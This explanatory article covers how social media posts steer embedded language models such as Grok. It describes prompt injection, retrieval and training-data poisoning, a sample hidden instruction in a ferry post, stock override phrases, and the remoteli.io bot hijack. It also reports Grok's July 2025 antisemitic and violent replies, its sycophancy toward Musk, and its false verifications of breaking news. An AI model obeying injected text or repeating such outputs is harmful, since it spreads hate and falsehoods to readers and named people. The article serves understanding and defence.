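# Language models on social media and how ordinary-looking posts can steer them

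## How posts reach a language model inside a social platform

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and social media companies have been adding them to their own products since 2023. On X, formerly Twitter, a user can tag @grok under a public post and get a public written answer. Meta AI answers questions inside Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Threads. A language model that a social platform runs inside its own product is an *embedded model*.

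Much of what an embedded model uses is user-generated content, meaning text, images or video that the public can add to a site, so a post can change the model's answers. *Steering* means changing what a model says or does through content it reads, whether or not anyone intended the change. The difficult cases involve *ordinary-looking posts*, which break no visible rule and give a moderator no evident reason to remove them. A rumour repeated in good faith, a joke or a line in someone's profile can steer a model.

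### What the platforms run

X uses Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. (The company renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to the reference page *Grok* (2026), but nearly everything written about the incidents of 2025 uses the older name.) Grok is best known on X for its public replies. Users have been able to tag it in posts since March 2025 (heise online, *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*). In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts that called on it in the last week of August 2025. Users can also press a button on a post to get an explanation in a private chat window.

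A relative of Grok orders the main feed. PPC Land dates the announcement of its code to 20 January 2026, and X (2026) explains the method in the notes to a May update. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes the reader's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates how likely that reader is to do various things with each candidate post. The score is a weighted sum:

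$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. This ranker outputs probabilities and writes no text. It learns from what people do with posts, so people can steer it by clicking, but a sentence addressed to it would probably achieve little. The same release contains a moderation service, Grox, with classifiers that detect spam, sort posts by category and enforce policy.

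Meta's assistant runs on a model named Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company has been placing it in search bars, group chats and posts across its apps. It draws on public posts when someone looks up a place or asks what people are talking about, and its shopping mode searches Facebook Marketplace listings. On Threads, Meta is testing a feature similar to Grok, in which a user tags @meta.ai and gets a public answer, text-only for now, as Social Media Today reported. The test began in May 2026 in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. By late July, according to The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026), Meta was opening private chats with the assistant to Threads users everywhere, while the public account was still being tested in only those five countries. Users there could mute the account but not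 block it.

Reddit Answers responds to a user's question by summarising relevant posts and threads, as TechRadar's *Reddit to add new AI tool* described it at the test launch. Reddit (2025) told investors in its third-quarter call that it had started building the tool into its main search, which more than 75 million people were using each week. Support assistants, the chatbots that help with a locked account or a billing error, are another example, though most of what they read comes from the person asking for help.

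### From a tag to a published reply

An invented example shows where other people's text enters the model's input. A user, Ana, sees a post on X claiming that the bridge in her town will close on Monday. Somebody has replied that it will stay shut until spring. Ana responds to that reply, tagging @grok and asking whether this is right and how else she can get across.

1. The tag starts a program at X, which gathers the thread. Mei and colleagues distinguish the root post that opened the conversation, the post directly above the question, the question itself and Grok's reply. **Other people's text enters here:** two strangers wrote the two posts above Ana's.
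2. The program puts xAI's own instructions in front. No outsider writes these.
3. The model either answers directly or first requests a search. X states on its help page that Grok can decide whether to search public posts and the web. **Other people's text enters here:** say the search brings back eleven posts, a notice from the town council and a ferry company's web page.
4. Posts can bring details of their authors with them, such as a display name or a profile line. X may also supply data about Ana, to make the answer more personal. **Other people's text enters here,** in whatever the authors of those posts typed into their profile fields.
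5. The model writes an answer and X publishes it from the @grok account. The answer is now part of the thread. If another user tags Grok further down, Ana's question and Grok's own reply may be among the material for the next answer.

Products differ in the order of these steps and in how much of a thread they pass to the model. The companies publish only some details of how their systems work.

The model's *context* is all the text it receives for this one answer, from xAI's instructions to the ferry timetable. The *system prompt* is the operator's standing instructions, which come before any user text. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) call it the "pre-prompt" in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* and describe it as instructions about what kinds of answer to give and what behaviour to avoid. In *retrieval* (step 3), software fetches documents that match the question and adds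 them to the context so that the model can answer from them.

A single line in a system prompt can strongly affect a model's replies. In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore any source stating that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee for adding it without asking anyone, and the company removed it. Users could find the line because xAI lets people view its prompts. However, the programmer Simon Willison found that the history of xAI's published prompts did not include a line the company later blamed for antisemitic replies.

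### Why a post can work like an order

The operator's instructions and a stranger's post reach the model in the same form. Write $c$ for the whole context, with the system prompt, the thread, the retrieved pages and the question joined end to end. For an answer made of the tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_n$, a language model gives the probability

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

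and it produces the answer one token at a time from these probabilities. Every word of $c$ sits behind the same bar. The formula has no separate slot for text to obey and text merely to consult.

Developers add markers to show where the operator's words end and a user's begin, and they train models to give the operator's words priority. But that priority is a learned tendency, and it sometimes fails. Databases can separate commands from data more reliably, because a programmer can send the two through different channels. If a customer then types a command into the "name" field, the database stores it as a name instead of running it.

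*Prompt injection* is the use of input text to override a model's existing instructions. In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party writes the text, and the model follows it as an instruction when it should only process it as material. The user may never see the text.

Posts can also steer a model without containing an instruction. Suppose Ana's context holds eight posts saying the bridge will be shut until spring and one council notice saying it will reopen in two weeks. The eight posts make the model more likely to answer that the bridge will be shut until spring, but whether this is enough to change its answer depends on the model and the system prompt.

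### Four routes into the model

The thread is the most direct route. Anyone who can reply can add to it, and their posts can affect the model's answers immediately, but only in that thread. The operator partly determines how strongly earlier posts influence an answer. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI admitted that an instruction to follow the user's tone and context had led Grok to prioritise earlier posts in the thread, including unsavoury ones.

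Retrieved posts and pages reach further, because their writer doesn't have to know who will ask or where. In another statement that Willison quotes, xAI said that when people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The meme contained no instructions for the model. Deliberately putting false or promotional text on a page because a model is likely to fetch it is called *retrieval poisoning*. It works only if the search finds the text and the answer repeats it.

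Text also reaches the model through profile and advertisement fields. Users and advertisers can write whatever they like in short fields such as display names, bios, Marketplace listing titles and ad captions. Readers treat these as labels, but a model receives them as more text in its context. Software may attach them to a post without anyone choosing to quote them.

Posts can reach a model more slowly through its training data. X states that it may share public posts, the engagement with them, and public profiles (including bios and display names) with xAI to train Grok and other models. Users can opt out in their settings or make their accounts private. Text used in training alters the model itself, so it can affect conversations unrelated to the original thread, and deleting the post afterwards does not undo the training. Planting text for this purpose is called *training-data poisoning*.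 In experiments, the effect a single comment can have through training is rather different from the effect it can have through retrieval.

### Sincere posts, planted claims and hidden instructions

The example of Ana's bridge illustrates all three. Suppose first that the man who wrote "shut until spring" had misread a sign and wasn't thinking about Grok. His post would be sincere, but it could still put a wrong date into Grok's answer.

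Now suppose the ferry company's owner uses accounts that look like commuters' to write several friendly posts about how unsafe the bridge is and how pleasant the ferry is. The posts contain no commands, only false or promotional claims offered as evidence. If they influence the model, it is because the model has no good way to distinguish the owner from a commuter.

In a third version, she posts a photograph of the harbour with an ordinary travel tip, and includes in the tip a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to recommend her ferry. A moderator in a hurry would miss the instruction because the text looks normal. This is an attempt at indirect prompt injection.

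People can use similar wording for different purposes. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky searched the web and their own files for stock phrases used to make a model disregard its instructions, and they report on Securelist that they selected just under a thousand pages containing them. Some came from job seekers, who hid flattering commands in their CVs, and some from advertisers. Other people put the phrases in plain view on personal pages and social media profiles as a protest against AI. On their website, a Brazilian artist forbade language models to use its contents and demanded that their responses contain a random word at every other word.

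The Kaspersky researchers assume that most of the protest texts address human visitors and that the people who post them don't expect a model to comply. So the artist's notice is worded as an instruction but meant as an opinion. I would classify it by what it can do, as would most engineers, because if a model obeys it, the reader gets a garbled answer whatever the artist meant. A moderator deciding whether to remove it, though, has good reason to care about its purpose. A filter that looks for known phrases would catch the artist's notice but miss the ferry owner's fake commuters. Kaspersky's search, too, could only find instructions in familiar wording.

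### What changes when the answer is public

In a private chat, the person asking has usually supplied most of the conversation. Threads on X have more participants. Several people may be arguing, the question may be about one of them, and the person who tags Grok controls only their own posts. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. The threads averaged about six posts, and the longest had up to 4,000 turns.

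Users also know that other people can read their exchanges with the model. Migliarini and colleagues point out that people on social platforms manage a visible identity, which gives them reasons to perform that they wouldn't have in a private chat. A user may want information from Grok, or a sentence to use against an opponent. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, but a single reply that spreads can still harm somebody's reputation.

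The answer also appears under the platform's name. If @grok repeats a stranger's false claim about the bridge, the platform's own account has published a claim that X was previously only hosting, and readers may take it for a neutral finding.

Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* contrasts Meta's side chats with the Threads replies. A side chat draws on a group conversation with several speakers, but only the person who asked can see the answer. Other people's messages can still steer that answer, and if they cause a mistake, the person who asked may be the only one able to notice it.

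### From Tay to indirect prompt injection

Social media users were steering chatbots before today's language models existed. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, sometimes by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Microsoft had also designed Tay to learn from its conversations, but the company has not published enough detail to show how much of the offensive output came from learning and how much from repetition.

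In a simpler case from 2022, the remoteli.io bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, posted remote jobs on Twitter and replied to people who asked about remote work. On 12 September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a user could make GPT-3 ignore its directions and do something else just by telling it to. The Decoder reported that within days Twitter users had got the bot to threaten people and accept full responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. They also got it to disclose its instructions, which were to respond positively about remote work. Willison named the problem "prompt injection". He considered possible defences but trusted none of them, because no number of automated tests could rule out an attack phrased in a way he had not thought of.

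The people who manipulated the remoteli.io bot wrote to it in public, so anyone could see what they were doing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the person using the model is innocent and the manipulation is in content the model retrieves. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, as well as on code-completion tools and their own test applications. In one demonstration, Bing Chat ran in the sidebar of the Edge browser, where it could read the open page, and instructions on the page that the user could not see changed its behaviour.

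Greshake and colleagues list possible harms including data theft, skewed summaries and undisclosed advertising, and they name social media posts among the places where an attacker could leave text for a search to find. Their paper predates Grok, which xAI first released in November 2023. They wrote mainly about attackers, but they also noted that retrieved text had already set off hostile answers by accident.

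## Sixteen hours in July 2025 when Grok copied the tone of extremist posts

For about sixteen hours on 7 and 8 July 2025, Grok's public account on X published antisemitic remarks, praise for Adolf Hitler and violent fantasies about a named man. According to xAI, a software update had restored some old instructions that led Grok to copy the tone and views of the posts it was answering. Many of those posts were openly hateful, so they don't meet the definition of ordinary-looking, but by xAI's account they steered the model without hidden commands.

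### From the update to the apology

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice a difference. He had earlier accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it stated that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On Sunday 6 July, xAI changed Grok's public system prompt to tell it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

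Users soon noticed a change in Grok's politics, and Fortune (2025) described a rightward tilt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *No Grok No*. In one, a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood, and Grok answered that Jewish executives dominated the major studios and that critics linked this to "subversive" themes.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated the code that supplies Grok's input. The next day, Grok identified a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg" and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's Texas floods. It added "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase, about the surname. Grok had misidentified the woman. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok as early as 2021, and Israel National News reported that NBC News had found her name tag read "Nielsen". An X account using the Steinberg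 name had called the dead children "future fascists", but *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes it as a troll account.

Andrew Torba, who founded the far-right platform Gab, posted approvingly about the replies. Under his post, a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, and Grok replied "Adolf Hitler, no question". It later called the camps an effective method. Elsewhere it called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. CBS News reported that Grok several times admitted misidentifying the woman and then returned to antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

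Will Stancil, a liberal commentator in Minnesota, also became a target. A user asked Grok for a plan to break into his home, and TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk* reported that Grok supplied one that included sexual assault. In a press report preserved in the AI Incident Database, Stancil said he had counted hundreds of violent replies about himself by the end of the day. Grok used to refuse the kind of prompt that produced them. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) pointed out that a gunman had killed a Minnesota lawmaker only weeks before. Stancil said the people asking the questions unnerved him more than Grok did.

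xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, 16 hours and 13 minutes after the update. Around then the account called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error" and condemned Nazism. About an hour later, a statement on the account said that xAI was removing inappropriate posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it. For a while Grok answered only with images. xAI also took the "politically incorrect" line out of the public prompt that day.

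On Wednesday, Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X without saying whether her decision was related to the incident. Turkey had blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. On Wednesday night, xAI launched its next model, Grok 4. Late on Friday 11 July, xAI wrote that it was deeply sorry for Grok's "horrific behavior", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported.

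### The instructions that came back

xAI located the fault "upstream" of the bot, in software that runs before the model and puts its context together. The underlying language model, it said, played no part. The Monday update caused this software to append a block of retired instructions that nobody had meant to use again. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page that reproduces xAI's statement, lists eleven of them. Several look harmless, such as the instruction to reply in the language of the post and the one to admit when guessing.

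To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the fault persists. It blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One described Grok as not afraid "to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response. The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human", be engaging, and not repeat information already in the original post.

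Suppose five people in a thread are trading jokes about Jewish surnames, and one of them tags Grok. Their posts make similar text more probable. Grok's training and system prompt ordinarily counteract this, but the revived lines instructed it to match the tone of the posts. xAI's statement does not discuss how the three lines interact, but the ban on repetition may have made the problem worse, because a model that has to match a joke's tone without restating it will tend to add something new in the same vein. The published reply can then influence the next answer. Mowshowitz suggested a similar feedback loop, in which a model that has produced extreme text goes on to predict what someone who writes such text would write next.

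xAI said that it normally tests each new model alone, and then tests it again once it is connected to the bot, including against the range of personas found on X. The Monday update involved no new model and no intended change to the prompt. That may be why it reached the public without setting off those tests, though xAI did not say whether anyone had run them.

### Were the replies prompted?

Musk gave a shorter explanation on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that he also blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. Compliance fits some of the responses, since the question under Torba's post invited Grok's answer and the people who asked for plans to attack Stancil got them. But Stancil's account suggests that Grok had refused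 users' violent prompts before, and compliance doesn't explain why it stopped refusing. Musk's remark about a regression is closer to xAI's account.

Critics complained instead that some of the replies had no prompt at all. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* noted antisemitic comments in threads without clear context. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reported that Grok used the number 88, a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", and mentioned Steinberg when nobody had asked about her.

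A remark can be unprompted by the user and still be caused by something else in the context. If xAI is right, there should be many such remarks, because a model that copies a thread's tone will do so even when the question is innocent. The number 88 fits this explanation well, since it appeared late in a thread where Grok had already posted "Heil Hitler" and a user had asked for a joke about the Holocaust.

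The references to Steinberg are harder to explain by copied tone, which can't supply a name that is missing from the thread. Another of the revived instructions might have led Grok to the name. It required Grok to mention any news or backstory related to a post, and a search that Tuesday for posts about the floods could easily have turned up the Steinberg quarrel. CBS News reported that users thought Grok was drawing on far-right troll accounts. This explanation is a guess, because xAI did not blame that instruction and has not published what Grok retrieved.

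The timing also limits how much the revived lines can explain. NBC News was reporting Grok's rightward tilt on Monday, before the update went live. The more likely cause of that tilt is the prompt that xAI had deliberately changed the day before. Its "politically incorrect" line drew much of the press's attention and probably contributed to Tuesday's outbreak. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the revised prompt xAI published after the incident still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they had empirical support. There was no second outbreak on the same scale in July. This supports xAI's view that the instructions about tone were the main cause, but only mildly, because xAI had also introduced a new model by then.

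### What outsiders can and cannot check

xAI said that none of its other services had the problem. Mowshowitz wrote at the time that, by all reports, Grok's private chat was behaving normally. If the same model went wrong in one product and not in another, the cause must lie in what surrounds it: the instructions, the threads or the filters. Only xAI knows whether both products were running the same version. Futurism relayed a report in The Information in which someone who had worked closely with Grok models said that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies. The same person thought that a new version on X lacked some basic controls that developers usually add after the first stage of training.

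On 12 July, a day after xAI's apology, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post. The two explanations could both be true, since a model trained on hateful text can write more of it, and a bad instruction can lead it to do so. But Musk's post is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model.

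News reports also quoted Grok's own explanation to users, that Musk's "recent tweaks" had turned down its "woke filters". This explanation deserves almost no weight, because a model generally cannot inspect how its developers have configured it and will produce a plausible story when asked.

The surviving posts are a poor sample. People kept the most shocking ones, often after many attempts to provoke Grok, and X deleted many of the originals. Mowshowitz also warned that a message can contain invisible instructions that don't show in a screenshot. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), a University of Minnesota law journal article, cites screenshots that its author kept because X was taking the posts down. The evidence shows that Grok wrote such posts and roughly when, but not how many there were or what share of them users had asked for. xAI could settle most of the dispute by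 publishing how often Grok produced hateful replies to the same threads with and without each of the three lines.

### Seven months of Grok's replies

@GrokSet, the dataset of Grok threads collected by Migliarini and colleagues, covers seven months of 2025, including July, and contains 1,098,394 posts. The researchers divided each day into six-hour blocks and searched each block for replies by Grok, usually taking up to 300 conversations per block. They then traced each reply back through the posts above it in the thread. They recovered every message in about 90% of the threads.

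They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, an open-source program that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, obscene, threatening and so on. It flagged 366 of them, about 0.09%, which implies a total of roughly 400,000 replies. It classed 150 as obscene, 117 as toxic in a general sense, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit. Three people then read all 366 to see what had led up to them.

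The failures mostly followed two patterns. In *persona adoption*, a user tells Grok to play a character, and it follows the instruction at the expense of its usual restraint. One user asked it to translate a condolence message for flood victims in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words, and it did. In *tone mirroring*, Grok picks up the user's style without being asked. When a user swore at it while asking about a dead animal's feet moving in boiling water, it gave a correct explanation of heat and muscle proteins, full of profanity.

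Migliarini and colleagues read only the replies that the program had flagged, so they can't tell how often a hostile thread leads to a hostile answer. In the cases of trolling they examined, Grok usually turned the conversation to something harmless. When a user called it an "unsouled machine" and asked how a cartoon princess would handle "Jewish subversion", it rejected the premise and talked about the cartoon.

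At least one of the flagged insults dates from March, nearly four months before the July update revived the old instructions. Those instructions may also have been active in March, because they were once in regular use and xAI has not said when it retired them. The March insult is therefore not clear evidence that Grok mirrors hostility without them.

The researchers call their rate a conservative lower bound, because X may have removed the worst replies before they collected the data. Let $N$ be the number of replies Grok posted, $T$ the number that were toxic, and $D$ the number of toxic ones deleted before collection. The measured rate can then be no higher than the true one:

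$$\frac{T-D}{N-D} \le \frac{T}{N}$$

If X had deleted 634 toxic replies in addition to the 366 that remained, the true rate would be about 0.25%, but the dataset would look the same. The method is especially vulnerable to deletions because each search started from a reply by Grok. If that reply had been deleted, the dataset might miss the whole exchange.

@GrokSet covers July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler, but contains no reply flagged as an "identity attack", Detoxify's label for abuse aimed at a group. One likely reason is that replies were deleted. Another is that the researchers had cut their sample that month to about 150 conversations per block while they adjusted the crawler. The sixteen hours fell within about three blocks, so the dataset can include only about 450 conversations from that period. By comparison, users were calling on Grok about a million times a day in late August.

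The scoring procedure may also have hidden some attacks. The program checked a reply for particular categories only if its general toxicity score was very high, and then gave it the first label that fitted. It checked for obscenity before identity attack, and obscenity had a lower threshold. A reply that both swore and abused an ethnic group could therefore be labelled only as obscene.

Programs of this kind respond mainly to wording. "Every damn time" seems mild unless the reader knows that it refers to a Jewish surname, and 88 looks like an ordinary number. The answer about Hollywood executives reads like a dry summary of other people's opinions, and a false accusation against a stranger can be polite. @GrokSet's version handled English and six other languages but not Polish, so it could not have properly assessed the replies the Polish government complained about. If the purpose is to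 measure harm, it also made errors in the other direction, such as flagging a sweary lesson about muscle proteins that would hurt few people. The sample may also lean towards controversial threads, where toxicity is more likely. The figure of 0.09% is best read as a measure of conspicuously rude replies that remained on the site.

### Praise for Musk and abuse on request

In November 2025, users found that Grok would rate Musk above almost anyone at almost anything. It ranked him among the ten greatest minds in history and rated him above the basketball player LeBron James in "holistic fitness", according to PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best*. People then asked it to compare him with others at sexual and disgusting feats, and it again declared him the winner. The posts later disappeared. Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial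 prompting" into making absurdly positive statements about him.

That is a fair description of the obscene comparisons, which users designed to embarrass him. It fits the comparison with James less well, because asking who is fitter doesn't determine the answer, and Grok kept choosing Musk. PC Gamer's writer thought it extremely likely that Musk had taken steps to make Grok flatter him. The answers are consistent with that, but also with an unintended bias. A simple test would have been to ask the same questions with another executive's name in place of Musk's. If Grok had praised that person as lavishly, the wording of the questions would be the more likely cause.

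In March 2026, users asked Grok for vulgar remarks about football clubs. It blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died, although an inquest had cleared the supporters in 2016. When asked to attack Manchester United, it made a remark about the 1958 Munich air crash, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* reported. X's representative later told British MPs that this was unacceptable and that the company was building "robust guardrails", according to Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026).

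Users asked for the vulgarity, so these replies are closer to persona adoption than to the mirroring xAI described in July. Deleting an instruction to match a thread's tone would not have prevented them. Grok needed to treat "be vulgar" as a request about style, not as a reason to repeat a false accusation about the dead.

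## Rumours as evidence when users ask Grok to check breaking news

Some users got Grok to insult the Hillsborough dead by asking for vulgarity, but users more often ask it whether a post they doubt is true. In the first hours after an attack or an air strike, Grok may have few sources except other posts, some of them false. Those posts can steer the answer without containing any instruction, because they look like evidence. Someone can then cite Grok's reply as proof of the rumour.

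### What people ask for, and who sees the answer

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from Grok's first twelve weeks as a public bot, March to May 2025. In 79.8% of the pairs, the user had tagged Grok inside an existing thread, usually beneath somebody else's claim. A language model sorted the prompts by purpose and classed 54.4% as requests for information (36.6%) or verification (17.8%), 12.5% as debate and 9.9% as jokes. These shares are approximate because two research assistants who labelled 500 of the pairs often disagreed with the model, and sometimes with each other.

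Grok's median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. About three quarters of the users tagged Grok only once.

Migliarini and colleagues argue that users treat Grok as an arbiter in political disputes. When they grouped the threads in @GrokSet by topic, the largest groups included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. One user asked which of three presidential candidates a Nigerian voter should choose based on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". That exchange fits their description, but it is less clear how common such exchanges are, because they base the argument on the ten most frequent of 1,112 topics and a reading of examples.

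Users ask Grok to settle disputes but don't show its answers much approval. Within the same thread, excluding the post that started it, Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. Users quoted Grok's posts slightly more often, an average of 0.68 times compared with 0.55 for people's posts, though the margins of error overlap. This matters a little because users can carry Grok's answer into another argument by quoting it. They can also use screenshots, which these figures don't count.

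Some requests for verification are not real questions. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026, and the model they used for coding classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account Used To Bait* (2026) describes an account, labelled as parody in its profile, that used as bait both imitation newspaper headlines and a caption asking Grok whether the story was real.

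### Why repetition can pass for confirmation

Suppose a report of an explosion is three times as likely to appear if the explosion happened as if it did not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds that it happened by three:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{reports})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{reports})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times 3^{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of independent sources, which can be far smaller than the number of posts. Four independent witnesses multiply the odds by 81. Four accounts repeating one witness multiply them by only three, and if that witness made the story up, the copies add more posts but no evidence.

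A journalist tries to work out $k$ by asking each person how they know. A model that receives the posts as text has fewer clues, because people reword what they copy and leave out where they found it. Developers can train a model to prefer established sources, but those sources may not have reported anything in the first hour. The model could then wrongly conclude from the lack of news reports that nothing happened.

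Researchers have deliberately produced this kind of failure in programs built to detect misinformation. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that use the comments beneath a news item to mislead the program judging it. In one case, the attackers selected and inserted real users' comments instead of writing new ones. The tests used the sort of material Grok reads in a thread, though they did not involve Grok itself.

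X's other system for correcting posts, Community Notes, is slower. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note once raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that requests to verify a post came a median of six hours after the post, while the first helpful note took 21 hours. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, users had asked Grok before the note appeared. Only 4.9% of the posts that users asked Grok about received a note, displayed or not.

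Wack and Warren's newer sample shows a similar imbalance. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds, while just 3.3% of the questioned posts ever displayed a note. But only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, so a reader could not have worked out $k$ from those answers either.

### A fake airport in June 2025

After Iran struck back at Israel in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, drew more than 6.8 million views on X. The man who uploaded it insisted it was real and dared people to ask Grok. When he asked Grok himself, it called the video "likely fabricated". Other users kept asking, and Grok answered 312 times.

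DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) compares those answers. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of them said the Tel Aviv airport had been damaged, and another 3% said the damage was at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. Each tag starts a new answer with its own context, so a correct reply to one user does not carry over to the next.

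Grok's mistakes also had causes other than false posts. It claimed to read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. It also attributed the damage to a real Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion Airport on 4 May. Grok cited accurate coverage from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN to support its verdict on a second AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. That coverage showed only that such a scene was plausible, not that the video was genuine.

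The earliest screenshot of the Community Note dates from 2.39 p.m. US Eastern time. Grok was citing the note by 2.40 and used it 67 times as grounds for calling the airport video inauthentic. Grok's accuracy improved, though a few replies still accepted the video. Community Notes are also written by users, so in this case user-generated content steered Grok in a useful direction.

Grok did better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The post spreading it had more than four million views, and its author had made the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined over 170 replies about the rumour and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. It may have helped that there was no footage to misread.

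### The invented hero of Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestled a rifle from one of them. That night, posts on X misidentified him as Edward Crabtree, a 43-year-old IT professional who did not exist. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, traced the name to an article on a website set up the same day.

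The article was on X by 9.46 p.m., less than three hours after the attack began, according to Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation about the Bondi* (2025). At 12.20 a.m. Nathan Ruser, an analyst at an Australian think tank, posted that the story was AI-generated disinformation. Five minutes later Grok told a user that Crabtree had disarmed the gunman. It repeated this to several people over the next hour or so, then began to give both names. Later it called the Crabtree story fake news from a newly created website, but at 4 a.m. it still occasionally named Crabtree as the hero.

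Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* describes how one of the wrong answers arose. A user who resented a viral post praising al-Ahmed told Grok to give the hero's real name, and Grok correctly named al-Ahmed. A second user then gave Grok the contents of the fake article. Grok named Crabtree instead, adding that he had been "shot twice" and was in line for a bravery award. The second user had only supplied a document that looked like news, without telling Grok to lie. Other accounts tried the same thing with mixed results.

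Someone else replied to a post about al-Ahmed that the man's name was really Edward Crabtree, then asked beneath their own reply, "@grok who's edward crabtree?" The wording probably helped the hoax, because a search for Crabtree would mostly find the fake article and people repeating it, since newsrooms don't write about people they have never heard of. If the question had been about the man who disarmed the Bondi gunman, a search would have found reporters' accounts of al-Ahmed.

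Whether this was retrieval poisoning depends on the intent of the website's maker, whose identity is hidden by a privacy service. The maker could have meant the page for human readers and not expected Grok to use it. Startup Daily's writer doubted that Grok's answers travelled far and thought that people mostly used them to reinforce what they already believed. The answers still harmed al-Ahmed, who was in hospital with gunshot wounds while strangers used Grok to argue that someone else had done what he did. Information Age received the reply "Legacy Media Lies" when it asked xAI for an explanation.

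### Real footage of a bombed school in February 2026

Grok can also tell people that something real is fake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab and killed at least 160 people, most of them children. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) follows Grok's answers about one video of the aftermath. Grok first said the clip showed the 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When a user asked for proof, it linked to an old news broadcast. When a user objected that the two did not look alike, Grok replied that the crowds, the smoke and even a silver car matched, and that there had been no strike on an Iranian school.

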